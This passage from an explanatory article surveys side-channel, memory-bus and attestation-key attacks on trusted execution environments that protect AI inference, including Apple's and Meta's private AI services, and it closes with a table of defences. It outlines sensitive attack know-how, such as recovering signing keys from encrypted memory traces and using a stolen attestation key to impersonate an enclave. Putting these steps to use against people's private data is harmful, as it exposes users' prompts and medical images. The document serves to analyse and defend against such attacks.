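where d is the secret key, k is a secret number used only once, z is a hash of the message, and s and r make up the signature. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get d = (s·k − z) / r. For example, if z is 4, r is 5, s is 8 and k turns out to be 3, then d is (8·3 − 4) / 5 = 4. (Real signatures use enormous numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit.)

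The signing program uses k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a small table. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, the researchers could build a dictionary of encrypted table entries, match the selected entries against it, and recover the key from a single signature.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though the OpenSSL code was constant-time. The processors also support ciphertext hiding, but it blocks only host software.

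The researchers recovered keys rather than X-rays or prompts, but the bus also carries the ciphertext and memory addresses that other attacks need. CipherSteal reconstructs images from changes in ciphertext. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that a physical observer can see an enclave's unencrypted memory addresses. The processor uses the bus only for data that isn't in its caches, so lookups of common tokens might often stay hidden. But Llama-2-7B's embedding table is too large for many processors to cache in full, so lookups of rarer tokens would often reach the bus.

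### What a stolen attestation key gives away

An attacker with a stolen attestation key does not need to read traces. Suppose the hospital starts the usual key exchange by sending g^A to an enclave. The attacker intercepts the request, picks a secret number B, copies the correct program's hash from a public source, and signs g^A, g^B and the hash with a key that the stolen key certifies.

The signature and the hash both look right, so the hospital calculates the shared key g^(AB) and uploads the X-ray. The attacker chose B, so they can calculate the same key and decrypt the image. They can then run the network on an ordinary computer and return a genuine diagnosis, so the hospital would have no obvious reason to be suspicious.

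This gives the attacker an exact copy of the input without a recovery model, so there are no missing caps or invented shadows. Data-oblivious code doesn't help, because the program never runs inside a TEE. The attack requires the hospital to connect to the attacker's computer, which is easy for a malicious host to arrange but harder for a stranger. The stolen key alone can't decrypt earlier uploads, because genuine enclaves chose a new secret B for each session.

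Chuang and colleagues showed that this works against real software by attacking dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, and two programs built on it, one of them a web interface for a language model. They ran the programs without TEE protection, yet passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. They used a genuine graphics chip attestation from another computer, and the user's software accepted it because nothing tied the graphics chip to the machine that was supposed to contain it.

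The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that a stolen key lets "any hacker" pose as genuine SGX hardware. One compromised machine can therefore put users of other machines at risk, unless their software checks which processor signed the attestation.

### Why Intel and AMD did not fix the attacks

Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay. It said it had published these limits in 2021 and would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the later attack and confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

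On fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, Intel offers an optional mode that checks whether anyone has altered the memory. This can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it should make little difference to WireTap or TEE.fail, which can read the ciphertext without changing it.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out a fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's 2020 white paper had excluded attacks on a running machine's memory bus on the grounds that they were very complex and required a lot of access and resources. That argument is weaker now that the equipment can cost less than 50 euros, though the attacker still needs physical access to the server.

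AMD has released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, although it stressed in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the flaw was outside the threat model. An update could fix that flaw, but the memory encryption is built into the chip, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the encryption on existing processors.

Both companies therefore rely on the data centre to keep attackers away. KU Leuven's researchers point out that maintenance staff or a government carrying out large-scale surveillance could install an interposer, and that the attack leaves no trace. A guarded building is a real defence for a hospital worried mainly about hackers, but it protects far less well against the company that owns the building.

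Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from processors known to be in secure places. Intel says a platform's owner can support such checks by identifying the certificates of the machines it controls. This would make a key stolen from a hobbyist's server useless, but a key that an employee stole from an approved server would still pass. The approach therefore limits who could carry out the attack but doesn't remove the leak.

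### Enclaves on graphics chips

Most large language models run on GPUs, but for years TEEs protected only the CPU. NVIDIA extended the protection to its H100 chip and then to its Blackwell generation. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from reading a protected region of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA reports that inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. That is a best case, but it is far faster than inference under homomorphic encryption.

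NVIDIA's H100 switches off all its performance counters in confidential mode to protect against side-channel attacks, according to the slide deck *Hopper Confidential Computing*. The GPU attack by Ding and colleagues relied on such counters, so it should not work in the same form in that mode.

An H100 in confidential mode may still leak information through its running time and total power use, because keeping the host out of the GPU's memory does not by itself make every computation take the same time or use the same power. Earlier studies inferred private facts from these signals on NVIDIA's A100, but the A100 has no confidential mode, so the results do not show how much an H100 leaks.

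Independent researchers find NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing hard to check. Only the driver's kernel module was open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered, incomplete documents and relied on informed guesses for parts that experiments could not reach. The study also reported security weaknesses to NVIDIA.

The CPU normally runs the tokeniser that Hornetz and colleagues attacked, so a service with the newest confidential GPU could still leak its users' prompts before they reach the GPU.

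### Private AI services

Apple, Meta and Google have built services that process personal requests in protected environments on their servers, and Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple began with servers that use its own chips, but NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* announces that NVIDIA's GPUs will help expand the service. The protections and leaks of GPU enclaves will therefore also matter to Apple's users.

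Meta uses TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of messages that are otherwise end-to-end encrypted (readable only by the people in the conversation). On 13 May 2026, it announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta AI in which Meta is not supposed to be able to read the conversation. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls this the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years, because the protection comes from the system's design rather than a contract.

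Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, lists other protections besides the TEE. None is mainly a defence against side channels, but they do affect what an attacker can gain:

- Stateless processing means that the service keeps nothing after answering. This shortens the time in which an observer can measure private data, and follows Fu and colleagues' advice to clear a model's stored state after each session.
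- Anonymous routing hides who sent a request. An attacker who recovers a prompt may not know whose it is, unless the text gives this away, and cannot easily steer one person's requests to a server fitted with a probe.
- Verifiable transparency lets outsiders inspect the software that the service runs. They can look for a leaky tokeniser before an attacker finds it, although Barczentewicz considers Meta's transparency still partial.

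Traces would still reveal the content of prompts if the tokeniser's or model's memory accesses depended on the text. Meta would also be well placed to collect such traces, because it can profile the same software on its own hardware.

The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several flaws that undermined its privacy, all of which Meta has since patched. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) emphasizes missing checks and "unmeasured" inputs, which the attestation hash does not cover. For example, an enclave might read its settings from a file supplied by the host, while the hash covers the program but not the file. The host could then change a setting so that the program writes messages to a log, and the attestation would still look correct.

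A flaw of this sort, like a stolen key, can expose the plain text without any analysis of traces. Once the flaw is fixed, the software can still leak through page faults and running time. An audit that finds no problems with attestation is therefore weak evidence that the software has no side-channel leaks, unless the auditors also record traces from different prompts and compare them, as Grover and colleagues did for images.

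### Better than an ordinary server, weaker than a phone

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs solve the privacy problem created by AI features that send messages to a company's server. They contrast these features with end-to-end encryption, where mathematics helps guarantee that a messaging company cannot read the messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

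*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, goes further, arguing that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It says such a service must promise to keep data on the machine, run exactly the software the user expects, and prove this to the user. TEE.fail shows why all three promises must hold together, since someone who can forge the proof can also break the other two.

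*Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, published in Tech Policy Press, also concludes that TEEs cannot provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. Side channels support this conclusion because an enclave must process the decrypted message on hardware that someone else controls.

Barczentewicz considers hardware-backed confidential computing the most credible way to combine the most capable AI models with reasonable data safety. An administrator may be able to read a conversation on an ordinary server straight from memory or a log, but with a well-built enclave they have to either profile the software and then collect and decode traces, or install equipment in the server. That takes skill and deliberate effort, and is much harder to do to millions of people at once.

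With this protection, Meta cannot easily use these chats for personalised advertising, and its staff cannot review conversations that seem dangerous. He thinks the protection is worth both drawbacks.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare private AI services with. Such a service is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise paste a medical question into an ordinary chatbot, but it adds a new place where messages can leak for someone whose messages have never left an encrypted conversation. A small model on the user's own phone would avoid that risk but may not be good enough for the task.

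### Which defences work against which observers

Forough and colleagues still list side-channel leakage during text generation as an open problem in confidential computing. No single defence protects against every observer, so a service has to combine several and decide which leaks it can accept.

| Observer | Available defences | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | Padding, batching, or equal-sized packets at a constant rate | Total length and timing, unless the service hides both |
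| Remote user who times replies | Replies after a fixed time | Runs that take longer than the fixed time |
| Another program on the same machine | A separate machine, hyper-threading switched off, data-oblivious code | Activity in any hardware the two programs still share |
| Host software watching the CPU | Data-oblivious code, ciphertext hiding, filtered power readings | Running time, expert routing and skipped neurons |
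| Host software watching a confidential GPU | Protected GPU memory, performance counters switched off | Running time, and anything the CPU leaks before or after the GPU's work |
| Person with a power or electromagnetic probe | Masking, shuffling, shielding, guarded buildings | Signals that survive the masking, especially with repeated measurements |
| Person with a probe on the memory bus | Guarded buildings, randomised writes, data-oblivious code | Repeated values and memory addresses that the software does not hide |
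| Attacker with a stolen attestation key | Lists of approved processors, checks on a server's location | Every input sent to a fake enclave that passes the checks |
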